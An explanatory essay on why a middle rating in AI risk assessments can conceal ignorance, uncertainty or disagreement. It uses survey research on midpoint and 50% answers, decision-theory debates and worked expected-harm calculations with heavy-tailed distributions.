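# When ignorance is recorded as a middle value in AI risk assessments

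## What a middle rating can mean

A risk assessment is a judgement about what could go wrong with an activity or product, how likely that is and how bad the result would be. AI developers write these assessments before they release a model, regulators ask for them, and researchers survey experts to compare dangers. In many of these assessments and surveys, the assessor gives a single rating on a short scale, such as low, medium or high, or a number from 1 to 5. An assessor may answer "medium" or 3 after studying a risk and finding it moderate, or because they have no idea how large it is, and readers cannot tell which.

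The problem is older than AI and occurs wherever people rate risks on short scales. It matters especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, because some of the possible harms are very large and there is little evidence about them.

### What the assessor records

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of risk management. An organisation sets its scope and criteria, lists what could happen, analyses each item, decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if it is not, takes measures to reduce it. The rating comes from the analysis stage, which produces a level of risk. Safety standards treat this level as some combination of severity (how much harm) and likelihood. Depending on the form, assessors either rate severity and likelihood separately and combine them in a grid, or rate the combined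 level directly. A middle rating can therefore be a rating of severity, of likelihood or of the combined level.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets organisations express a risk estimate as a score, a grid or a probability distribution. Its examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The percentage range can convey far more information than the word. Ziosi and colleagues warn that misused numerical scores compress uncertainty and give a false impression of precision.

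### Ordinal scales, means, medians and tails

A scale that runs from negligible to catastrophic is ordinal, which means its levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The term goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, you can replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order, so the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 carry the same information as 1, 2, 3, 4, 10.

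The steps on a severity scale can be uneven. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave their expert panel five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" went up to 1 million deaths, and "catastrophic" began above that. Anyone who treats these levels as equally spaced counts a jump from dozens of casualties to hundreds of thousands of deaths as one unit.

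A rating can be summarized by its mean, median or tail risk. The mean is the average, found by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. The median is the level with half the probability on either side of it. Tail risk is the chance of an outcome at the far end of the scale (the tail), here level 5. The following three probability distributions over five severity levels show how much these summaries can diverge.

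| Distribution | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Even | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Split | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3 | 3 by convention |

All three distributions have a mean of 3. The mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 for the split distribution and 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) for the even one. But the chance of the worst level is 0% when level 3 is certain, 20% for the even distribution and 50% for the split one. If each level is assigned an amount of harm, the three can also differ greatly in expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

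The means agree only because of how the levels are numbered. If level 5 is labelled 10, the means become 3, 4 and 5.5, although no one's beliefs about the risk have changed. Stevens pointed out that relabelling an ordinal scale without changing its order can change which case is at the mean but not which is at the median. For the split distribution, however, every level from 1 to 5 is a median, and the usual convention of taking the point halfway between the two extremes again assumes equal spacing. The chance of the top level stays at 0%, 20% and 50% however the scale is numbered.

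Stevens granted averages of ordinal ratings "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, but said they are wrong to the extent that the steps between ratings are unequal. The steps are very unequal on a scale whose top two levels each cover several orders of magnitude, so the error is large.

### Four states behind the same 3

The simplest reason to give a 3 is good evidence that the risk is moderate. The assessor has looked at comparable cases, and nearly all fall at level 3. Some AI risks have been studied well enough to make this possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, finds robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. An assessor with such evidence can hold something close to the concentrated distribution, and one more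 study will probably not change the rating much.

A single assessor may instead have thought hard about a risk and still be unsure how severe it would be. Every level may look possible, as in the even distribution. Or the outcome may depend on one unknown, such as whether a safeguard will hold against a determined attacker. If almost nothing happens when the safeguard holds and the harm is extreme when it fails, the assessor's own estimate follows the split distribution. A form with one box gives the assessor no way to report this uncertainty, and 3 is the natural compromise. Saeri and colleagues had their experts distribute 100 points over the five severity levels because a single category would hide each expert's uncertainty.

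An assessor with no information may also write 3 because the form requires an entry. This is a hidden don't-know, a middle rating from someone who has no view. It can easily be mistaken for the even distribution, which is a definite opinion that puts a one-in-five chance on catastrophe on the severity scale above. Few people who tick the middle box to get past a question would defend that figure, or 1% or 40%. Assessors in this position need time, data or somebody else to answer.

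Finally, a 3 can come from disagreement. If half of a panel rates a risk 1 and the other half rates it 5, the mean is 3, even though nobody gave that rating and each expert may be quite sure of their own. The useful next step is to ask why they differ. They may have different evidence, different ideas about how the harm would happen, or different readings of the question. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make the 3 look more certain without explaining the disagreement.

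These states can overlap. A panel can contain two well-informed experts who disagree and ten people with no view, and the average rating will again be near the middle.

### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

Writers on decisions use several words for not knowing, and use them inconsistently. "Risk" itself has two standard definitions. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition for frontier AI. Under that definition, stating the level of a risk requires some judgement of probability, which an uninformed assessor lacks.

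In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, a distinction later writers still use. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as in insurance. With Knightian uncertainty, they cannot form such a group because the situation is too unusual.

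Knight also conceded that in a single isolated case the distinction makes no difference to conduct. People turn their opinion into odds and feel about those odds as they would about any others. But he added that hardly any case is truly isolated, since one person makes many judgements and the errors partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. An AI developer that rates dozens of ordinary risks for each new model makes many judgements, so its errors may partly cancel, but a possible catastrophe looks more like Knight's exception.

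Ambiguity lies between measurable risk and complete ignorance. People have some information but little confidence in any one set of odds. Ellsberg (1961) made the case with imaginary bets in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. A person who must state a single chance of drawing red will find it hard to say anything but 50% for either urn, and this 50% corresponds to the 3 out of 5. But most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on the urn with known contents, whether the $100 prize was for drawing red or black.

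No single probability fits both choices. The first implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for black. But the two chances must add up to 100%. Ellsberg concluded that many reasonable people faced with ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

### Why frontier AI often counts as deep uncertainty

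RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the parts of a system work together, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. A divided panel can therefore be in deep uncertainty even if every member feels certain.

Frontier AI poses problems in all three respects. Computer Weekly, quoting the 2026 safety report, noted that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities, and that data on how common and severe the harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. Loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside human direction, has no relevant historical record from which to estimate a probability. As for values, Saeri and colleagues had to put deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy on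 one scale, and they acknowledge that the same level may not mean the same amount of harm in each column.

Some writers argue that the list of outcomes is also incomplete. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), people know neither what effects frontier models will have nor how likely those effects are. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this goes beyond Knight's problem, and they compare AI with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, but not how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, they argue, nobody can list all the harmful events that would need probabilities.

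A severity scale doesn't remove this difficulty. Every event, foreseen or not, falls on some level, so the probability of level 5 has to include unforeseen events. An assessor who adds up only the listed scenarios will underestimate that probability.

Not every AI risk belongs under deep uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence base uneven, and an assessor who recorded the risk from AI-generated media as "unknown" would be ignoring existing evidence.

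### Can a probability always be given?

Many statisticians and decision theorists would deny that "no information" is a separate state. In the best-known argument for this position, the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose choices obey a short list of consistency rules behaves as if they had attached a probability to every event. An assessor who claims to have no idea must still approve the release of a model or hold it back, and on this view an observer can infer something about the odds they accept from that choice. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists often suggest using subjective probabilities, which express a degree of belief, when frequencies cannot describe a lack of knowledge.

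Ellsberg offered the urns as a counterexample to the rules, and reported that Savage himself broke them when tested and stood by his choices. A defender of the rules can answer that Savage made a mistake, as other people do when they reason about probability. The dispute is still open, so it is also unsettled whether someone who knows nothing should count as holding the even distribution.

Even if Savage's side is right, the argument supports asking for probabilities but gives no reason to reduce them to a single rating. The concentrated, even and split distributions are all legitimate sets of probabilities, and an assessor who holds one of them loses most of that information by writing 3. A probability also doesn't describe the evidence behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* treats the strength of knowledge as a separate item, which decision makers can use when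 deciding whether to gather more data or change a plan.

### Two questions about the middle rating

Every summary leaves something out, so the first question about a middle rating is whether the lost information would have changed a decision. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards whenever the chance of level 5 exceeds 10%. The concentrated distribution falls under that limit and the even and split distributions exceed it, but the developer can't tell from a 3 alone which case applies. If the developer instead requires the same safeguards for anything rated 3 or higher, the missing detail doesn't affect the decision, because all three distributions lead to the same action.

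Other formats might record ignorance better than a single rating. Assessors could give a range of levels, a full distribution or a range of probabilities. They could also rate the quality of their evidence separately, or answer "unknown". Each option takes more effort to use well than a single rating, either for the assessor or for the person acting on the answer. Each also depends on the assessor's honesty, since someone with no view can assign 20% to each of five levels as easily as they can choose a 3.

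## Why people who do not know choose the middle

People who have no view use the middle of a scale to hide that they have none, and they do so often on unfamiliar topics. The best evidence comes from opinion surveys in which researchers asked people who had chosen the midpoint what they meant by it. In studies of probability questions, people use the answer "50%" in a similar way. Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public, and there is much less evidence about specialists.

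### Asking people what their midpoint meant

*Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) analysed face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain in April and May 2008. Each person answered one of three questions, chosen at random: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers. Each question had five possible answers, with a "neither/nor" option in the middle, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied". The answer card did not include "don't know", but interviewers recorded it when people volunteered it.

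Anyone who chose the midpoint was then asked whether they had no real opinion on the issue, an opinion "right in the middle", or neither. People who gave the last answer explained themselves in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| Question | Chose the midpoint (share of everyone asked) | Confirmed a middle opinion at the first follow-up (share of midpoint answers) | No opinion, after coding (share of midpoint answers) | Middle opinion, after coding (share of midpoint answers) |
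|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 16% | 79% | 18% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 13% | 84% | 13% |
| GM foods | 27% | 25% | 69% | 26% |

On the European Commission question, 29% of people said they didn't know, and about another 24% had no opinion but chose the midpoint. More than half the sample therefore had no view, and nearly half of those people had hidden it. Men had appeared significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women, but the difference was no longer significant after the people without an opinion were moved out of the middle, partly because the sample was smaller.

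These figures rely on people's own accounts of their answers, and Sturgis and colleagues had no independent measure of opinion to check them against. "I don't really have an opinion" was also the first reply offered, so a tired respondent could have picked it to finish sooner. The researchers deliberately chose issues that few people follow, and they expect fewer hidden don't-knows on familiar ones.

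### Saving face

Saying "don't know" to an interviewer means admitting ignorance. "Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" sounds like an opinion, and it is literally true of someone who has never thought about the Commission. Sturgis and colleagues therefore call these answers face-saving.

If the researchers are right, the habit should be most common among people who feel they ought to have an opinion. On the Commission question, about 45% of people who hid their lack of an opinion said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who admitted it. On GM foods, 36% of the first group and 24% of the second were interested in science. The difference on nanotechnology was in the same direction but small enough to be chance.

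Another possible explanation is that interested people are more willing to follow instructions and pick an answer from the card. The researchers tested this in October 2008 by putting the Commission and GM questions to 2,084 new people, half of whom saw "don't know" printed on the card. On the Commission question, the option raised "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but midpoint answers only fell from 25% to 24%. On GM foods, it had no clear effect on either. Even when "don't know" was on the card, roughly seven in ten midpoint answers came from people without an opinion.

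Later experiments found that offering a "don't know" option makes more difference. Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for choosing the midpoint in response scales*, surveyed 9,056 members of a Swedish online panel about raising unemployment benefits and increasing the number of wolves in Sweden. On the wolf question, the option cut the midpoint's share of the ratings from 41% to 33%. But among those who still chose the midpoint, 54% gave only reasons unrelated to a middle position, such as lack of knowledge or interest, compared with 61% without the option.

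Wetzelhütter's *Scale sensitive response behavior* reports an experiment with 1,282 Austrian students in which the option reduced middle answers by 7 to 17 percentage points. The reduction was larger among students who had not voted in student elections and so probably knew less about the survey's subject, student participation. Both surveys were online, so nobody heard respondents admit ignorance. That may explain why the option worked better than in the British interviews, although the topics and scales also differed.

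The Swedish team also checked whether people without knowledge choose the middle or spread across the scale. In a second survey, they asked people who chose each of the five answers to the wolf question for their reasons. In the preliminary results, 48% of people at the midpoint mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with at most 4% at any other point.

### Low effort and real neutrality

Some people choose the middle to avoid thinking about the question. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. A satisficer may lean towards one side and could say so if pressed, whereas someone who chooses the middle because they don't know has no leaning to report.

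In a 2009 study that Sturgis and colleagues discuss, Malhotra and colleagues asked people who chose the midpoint whether they leaned to one side. Using the replies did not make the measurements more valid, so they concluded that these people "belonged" at the midpoint. Sturgis and colleagues object that the test can detect a concealed leaning but not a missing opinion. Their own result on interest also fits poorly with low effort as an explanation, because low effort should be most common among people who care least about the topic. The result doesn't show that low effort is rare, though, because they compared only people who had no opinion.

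Other people choose the midpoint because they hold a middle position. Lindgren and colleagues counted seeing good arguments on both sides, or wanting to keep things as they are, as reasons that show a true middle position. When there was no "don't know" option, 35% of people at the midpoint gave only such reasons on the question about unemployment benefits, compared with 27% on the question about wolves. In a risk assessment, the equivalent is an assessor who has good evidence that the risk is moderate.

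The wording of the middle option limits how far the British percentages apply to risk ratings. An assessor who writes "medium" is making a claim about the risk, but a survey respondent can choose "neither agree nor disagree" without claiming anything about the issue. For this reason, Sturgis and colleagues expected the "neither/nor" wording to attract more hidden don't-knows. Earlier experiments had used midpoints that stated a definite position, such as keeping marijuana laws "the same as now". Offering those midpoints drew few people away from "don't know". In one set of studies, the average difference was 2 percentage points and was not statistically significant. An assessor with no view may therefore be more reluctant to write "medium" than a survey respondent is to choose "neither/nor".

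### When "50%" means "no idea"

Probability questions are a closer comparison, because 50% is also a definite claim. When people estimate the chance of an unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer, a surprising number answer 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess of 50s to questions that let people supply any number. Some respondents seem to think "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea, and write 50. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

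In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. Respondents were more likely to say they did not know after answering 50% than after giving any other answer. People with less education and weaker number skills were more likely to answer 50%, and their greater tendency to report not knowing accounted for the link. The "don't know" estimates were also worse, tracking people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists less closely than the estimates people stood by.

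Researchers can also find empty answers by looking for contradictions. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used a US survey from 1999 to 2001 about the future value of a $1,000 investment in shares. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible after a year, then the chance that the investment would exceed certain amounts. Someone who gives $600 as the lowest possible value should be nearly sure of ending up with more than $500, so putting that chance at 50% contradicts their first answer. By this test, at least 65% of the answers of 50% carried no information. But 50s made up at most 70% of all the empty answers, and most of the other empty answers were round numbers such as 20 or 85. Deleting every 50 would therefore remove some real estimates and leave many empty answers.

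The format of a forecast also affects how often people choose the middle. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) showed 1,202 people an invented intelligence forecast about a group of civilians in danger. Some read that an outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", some read the word with a range of percentages, and some read only the range. When asked what probability the analyst had in mind, 23.3% of those who saw only words answered exactly 50, compared with 5.5% of those who saw words and numbers and 2.6% of those who saw only numbers.

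Mandel and Irwin found no link between number skills and answering 50, although the study of survival estimates did. The people who answered 50 also didn't give wider ranges around their estimates, which people aware of their own uncertainty might do. In the words-only group, a quarter of them gave the same figure for both the lowest and the highest probability the analyst could have meant. The researchers suspect that some people cannot turn a word like "likely" into a number. If so, an answer of 50 can come from trouble with the scale as well as from ignorance of the subject.

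### Which way the error runs

When people who don't know answer 50%, they pull the group's estimate towards the middle, making small risks look larger and large risks look smaller. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. If 90 people out of 100 know this and answer 1%, and the other ten don't know and answer 50%, the average is 5.9%, nearly six times the true chance. If the true chance is 90%, the same ten people pull the average down to 86%. Mandel and Irwin found both errors in one experiment. NATO's scale defines "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "likely" as 60% to 90%, but the words-only group's median answer for each was at or very near 50%.

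The same applies to a severity scale from 1 to 5. Someone with no view who answers 3 understates a risk that belongs at level 5 and overstates one that belongs at level 1. Understating a serious danger can leave it without safeguards, while overstating a minor one spends effort on it.

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether a middle answer is too high or too low. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before a discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power fell in the 40–60% band. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%. Some of the audience may have meant "no idea", but people who attend such an event may also be unusually worried. They also chose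 from marked bands, which should discourage the habit of answering "fifty-fifty".

### Whether experts do the same

No published study appears to have tested whether AI experts sometimes give a risk a middle rating because they don't know. Such a test would ask them why they chose the middle, as Sturgis and colleagues did with the British public. The available evidence on specialists is indirect.

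In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) devised two ways to estimate how many 50s people would have given on a marked scale and to redistribute the excess 50s. They applied both to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution and the use of living organisms to clean up contamination. They evidently thought experts' answers could contain the same excess, but a statistical correction cannot identify which experts had no view.

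Peer review offers a larger sample of AI specialists, although they were rating papers, not risks. Sun and Kejriwal, in *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, examined 4,332 reviews from the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Less confident reviewers gave scores closer to the middle, as the face-saving account predicts, but the correlation was only 0.15, so confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in how extreme the scores were. Confident reviewers may also just be harsher. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that higher confidence went with slightly lower scores in 14,359 reviews for the 2023 conference.

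Many AI experts rate statements about risks outside their own specialism. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic AI risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27 and the few safety researchers in the sample averaged 1.57. Some academics may have chosen 3 because they did not know, but disagreement can also produce an average near 3. The statement that human-level AI is too far away to worry about averaged 2.98 across all respondents, even though 42% agreed with it.

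Some experts will choose "I don't know" when a survey offers it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of experts on what leading AI developers should do. The possible answers included both "I don't know" and a midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree". On whether developers should practise enterprise risk management (managing risk across the whole organisation), 25.5% chose "I don't know" and 11.8% chose the midpoint. On whether they should notify other developers, more respondents chose the midpoint (28.9%) than "I don't know" (15.8%). Nobody asked respondents why they chose the midpoint.

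AI researchers also don't answer 50% whenever a question is hard. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 of them how likely it was that AI systems can have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. The median was 1% for systems that existed in 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The median was 60% for whether people would be able to tell if an AI system had such experiences, which Dreksler and colleagues took as a sign that respondents were unsure. But individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points, so some respondents may have been quite sure that people could tell and others quite sure that they couldn't.

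Specialists know more about their subject, so they should have less need to choose the middle to hide ignorance. But they may also feel more pressure to have an answer, as the politically interested respondents in Britain seem to have done. That pressure is likely to matter most when specialists rate risks outside their own field, for example when a machine-learning researcher judges the danger of biological weapons.

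## Is the middle the right value for someone who knows nothing?

A middle rating from someone with no view may still be defensible. If the form requires an entry and every level seems equally possible, 3 looks like the fairest choice. The best argument for it has four premises:

1. The assessor must give one value.
2. With no information, every level deserves equal weight.
3. The mean of equal weights is the middle.
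4. The decision depends only on that mean.

If all four are true, an assessor who knows nothing should write 3. Readers also wouldn't need to tell this 3 from one based on good evidence, because both would justify the same decision. The argument fails for most serious risks, for two main reasons. First, equal weights give different answers depending on how the form divides the scale. Second, the top levels of a severity scale stand for so much more harm than the others that the mean rating is a poor guide to expected harm.

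Another, simpler argument for the middle doesn't use probabilities. A 3 can be wrong by at most two levels, but a 1 or a 5 can be wrong by four, so someone who wants to avoid a large error chooses 3. This only works if all two-level errors are equally bad, which would mean that rating a catastrophe as moderate is no worse than rating a trivial problem as moderate.

### Having to give one value

Choosing a single action, such as releasing a model or holding it back, doesn't require describing the risk with a single number, even though a form with one box forces the assessor to choose one level. A homeowner can decide to buy fire insurance without first settling on one level of fire damage. The usual reason for buying it is the small chance of losing the whole house.

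Even when a form allows only one value, that value doesn't have to be a central one. It could be the most likely level, the median, or the highest level that has at least a 10% chance. If an assessor gives each of five levels a 20% chance, no single level is most likely, the median is 3, and the highest level with at least a 10% chance is 5. Whether the middle is the right value therefore depends on what the value is meant to summarize.

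### Equal weight for every level

The case for equal weights comes from the principle of indifference, under which people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them all the same probability. In *Indifference*, van Fraassen follows Ian Hacking in tracing the first theoretical discussion of the principle to a 1678 note by Leibniz, who thought metaphysics could prove it.

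It had some impressive successes. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines will land across one. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every position and angle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. Several experiments since then have closely matched this prediction.

To assign equal weights, someone first has to decide which possibilities to weight equally. This is easy for a die, which has six faces, but in other cases people with the same information can divide the possibilities differently and get different answers. Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. Someone who treats all edge lengths as equally likely will say that a cube has a 1/2 chance of having an edge shorter than 1 cm. But those cubes have faces smaller than 1 square cm, and the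 largest possible face is 4 square cm, so someone who treats all face areas as equally likely will say 1/4. Someone who treats all volumes as equally likely will say 1/8, because the cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic cm and the ones in question are smaller than 1 cubic cm.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a set of such paradoxes in 1889. In the best known, someone draws a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle), and the problem is to find the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Spreading the probability evenly over the chord's endpoints gives 1/3, over its distance from the centre gives 1/2, and over the position of its midpoint gives 1/4.

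Severity scales have the same problem. Suppose an assessor knows only that an incident would cost between $1 million and $10 billion.

| What gets equal weight | Chance that the cost exceeds $1 billion | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar amount | 90% | about $5 billion |
| Every power of ten | 25% | $100 million |

If the five levels of a scale stand for $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, the midpoint is level 3 when measured in powers of ten but falls between levels 4 and 5 when measured in dollars. An assessor who knows only the range therefore has no more reason to call 3 the neutral answer than 4 or 5.

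Powers of ten seem more sensible, because someone who doesn't know a cost's order of magnitude shouldn't be 90% sure that it falls in the highest one. But the midpoint depends on where the range ends. If the worst incident could cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the midpoint rises from $100 million to $1 billion. An assessor who can justify both ends of the range already knows a good deal about the risk.

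More refined versions of the principle still require the choice. Under the maximum entropy rule, people adopt the distribution that adds the least information to what they already know. With five levels and no other information, that is again 20% for each level. For a continuous quantity such as cost, the result depends on whether they measure it in dollars or in powers of ten. Van Fraassen notes that the most sophisticated defences of deriving probabilities from symmetry came in the twentieth century, but he considers it settled that neither indifference nor any other purely logical rule determines a unique probability.

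### How the list of answers shapes the probabilities

People tend towards equal probabilities even when they have some information. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards equal shares for whatever categories the question listed. They suspect that people start with equal shares and then adjust them too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

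This is called partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the question divides (partitions) the possibilities. Wording alone can cause it. In experiments published in 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked about the weather in two ways. Asking whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week suggested two cases, yes and no, and moved answers towards 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday suggested seven cases and moved answers towards 1/7.

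Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, describes a replication by Ding and Feldman with 603 people in the United States. Ding and Feldman fixed their predictions and analysis in advance and found partition dependence in most of the scenarios. But seven of the eleven effects they measured were smaller than in the original experiments, and two were indistinguishable from zero, so the bias is probably real but weaker than the first studies suggested. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* also found the bias among non-experts who gave a range, with a lowest and a highest probability, even though, according to its abstract, such ranges had the potential to avoid the problem.

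Whoever designs a risk assessment form therefore has some influence over how likely a catastrophe appears. If a designer splits the top level of a five-level scale into "catastrophic" and "extinction", equal weights give the two new levels a combined chance of one in three, up from one in five for the old top level, even though the risk is the same. Saeri and colleagues had their experts distribute 100 points over five severity levels. An expert who knew little about a risk may have started from 20 points for each level, and so may have put more on "catastrophic" than they would have on a form with ten levels. Experts who knew the risk well should have been less affected.

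Splitting an event into parts has an even larger effect on what middle answers imply. An assessor with no view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe might answer 50%. If the form lists six steps that must all happen, and the assessor answers 50% for each one given the steps before it, the implied chance of catastrophe is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%. If the form lists six routes to catastrophe, any of which would be enough, answering 50% for each implies a 98% chance when the routes are independent.

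### From ratings to harm

Equal weights on levels numbered 1 to 5 give a mean of 3, but decisions usually depend on the harm each level stands for. If the five levels stand for harms of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the three distributions that all had a mean rating of 3 have very different expected harms.

| Distribution | Calculation | Expected harm | Share from level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated (all on level 3) | 100% × 100 | 100 | 0% |
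| Even (20% on each level) | 20% × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000) | about 2,222 | 90% |
| Split (half on level 1, half on level 5) | 50% × (1 + 10,000) | about 5,000 | more than 99.9% |

The even distribution has about 22 times the expected harm of the concentrated one, and the split distribution has about 50 times as much. Suppose a safeguard costs 1,000, in the same units as the harm, and would prevent the harm completely. Based on expected harm, the safeguard is well worth buying under the even and split distributions, but not when the assessor is certain of level 3. Someone who sees only the 3 would read it as a harm of 100 and reject the safeguard in all three cases.

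Even a small chance of the top level can greatly increase expected harm. If an assessor is 99% sure of level 3 and gives level 5 the remaining 1%, the expected harm is 199, almost double what it would be if level 3 were certain. The mean rating rises only from 3 to 3.02, and the increase disappears when the assessor rounds to a whole number.

The decision would depend only on the mean rating if every tenfold increase in harm mattered equally, so that going from 1 death to 10 was as bad as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Few people would accept this about deaths. It is more plausible for some financial losses, because a company that has already lost everything it owns may not care how much larger the damage gets. Regulators and the people harmed still would.

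### Wide ranges and fat tails

Real harms can be any size, not just one of five, so it helps to repeat the calculation with a continuous distribution. Analysts often use a lognormal distribution for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. In this distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Suppose the median harm is 100 and the assessor is 90% sure that the harm lies between 1 and 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, 100 is the midpoint of this range.

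The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the harm. On the log scale, a 90% range extends 1.645σ on each side of the median. The top of the range here is 100 times the median, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so σ is 4.605 / 1.645, or about 2.8. Multiplying the median of 100 by exp(2.8²/2), which is about 50, gives an expected harm of about 5,000. The mean is so far above the median because a harm of 10,000 exceeds the median by 9,900, while a harm of 1 falls short of it by only 99.

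The multiplier grows very quickly with the assessor's uncertainty:

| 90% range around a median of 100 | σ | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 2.8 | 50 |
| 0.1 to 100,000 | 4.2 | more than 6,000 |

A person who knows less about a risk has a wider range of estimates, which raises the expected harm even though the middle stays at 100. An uninformed assessor who records only the middle value leaves out the width of the range, which is the part of the calculation their ignorance affects most.

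These means, though, depend heavily on the outcomes the assessor knows least about. In the distribution with a range of 1 to 10,000, half of the expected harm comes from outcomes above about 250,000, which have a combined probability of about 0.26%. Nobody can check such a small probability against experience, and the figure follows from the choice of a lognormal curve. If something limits the harm to 10,000, the mean falls from about 5,000 to about 1,100. That is still 11 times the median, so the middle remains a bad guide.

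The economist Martin Weitzman studied an extreme form of this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). He considered analysts who don't know the basic parameters of the system they are modelling, such as how widely outcomes vary, and have to learn them from limited data. They must therefore average over many possible curves, including very wide ones. The result has a fatter tail than a single bell curve, meaning that probability falls more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman showed that learning from data doesn't remove this effect.

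With a fat enough tail, expected harm has no upper limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in harm is one-fifth as likely as the one before. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected harm as the last, and the total keeps growing for as long as the scale does. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem. If it applies, ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails, because the expected loss exceeds any finite cost of prevention.

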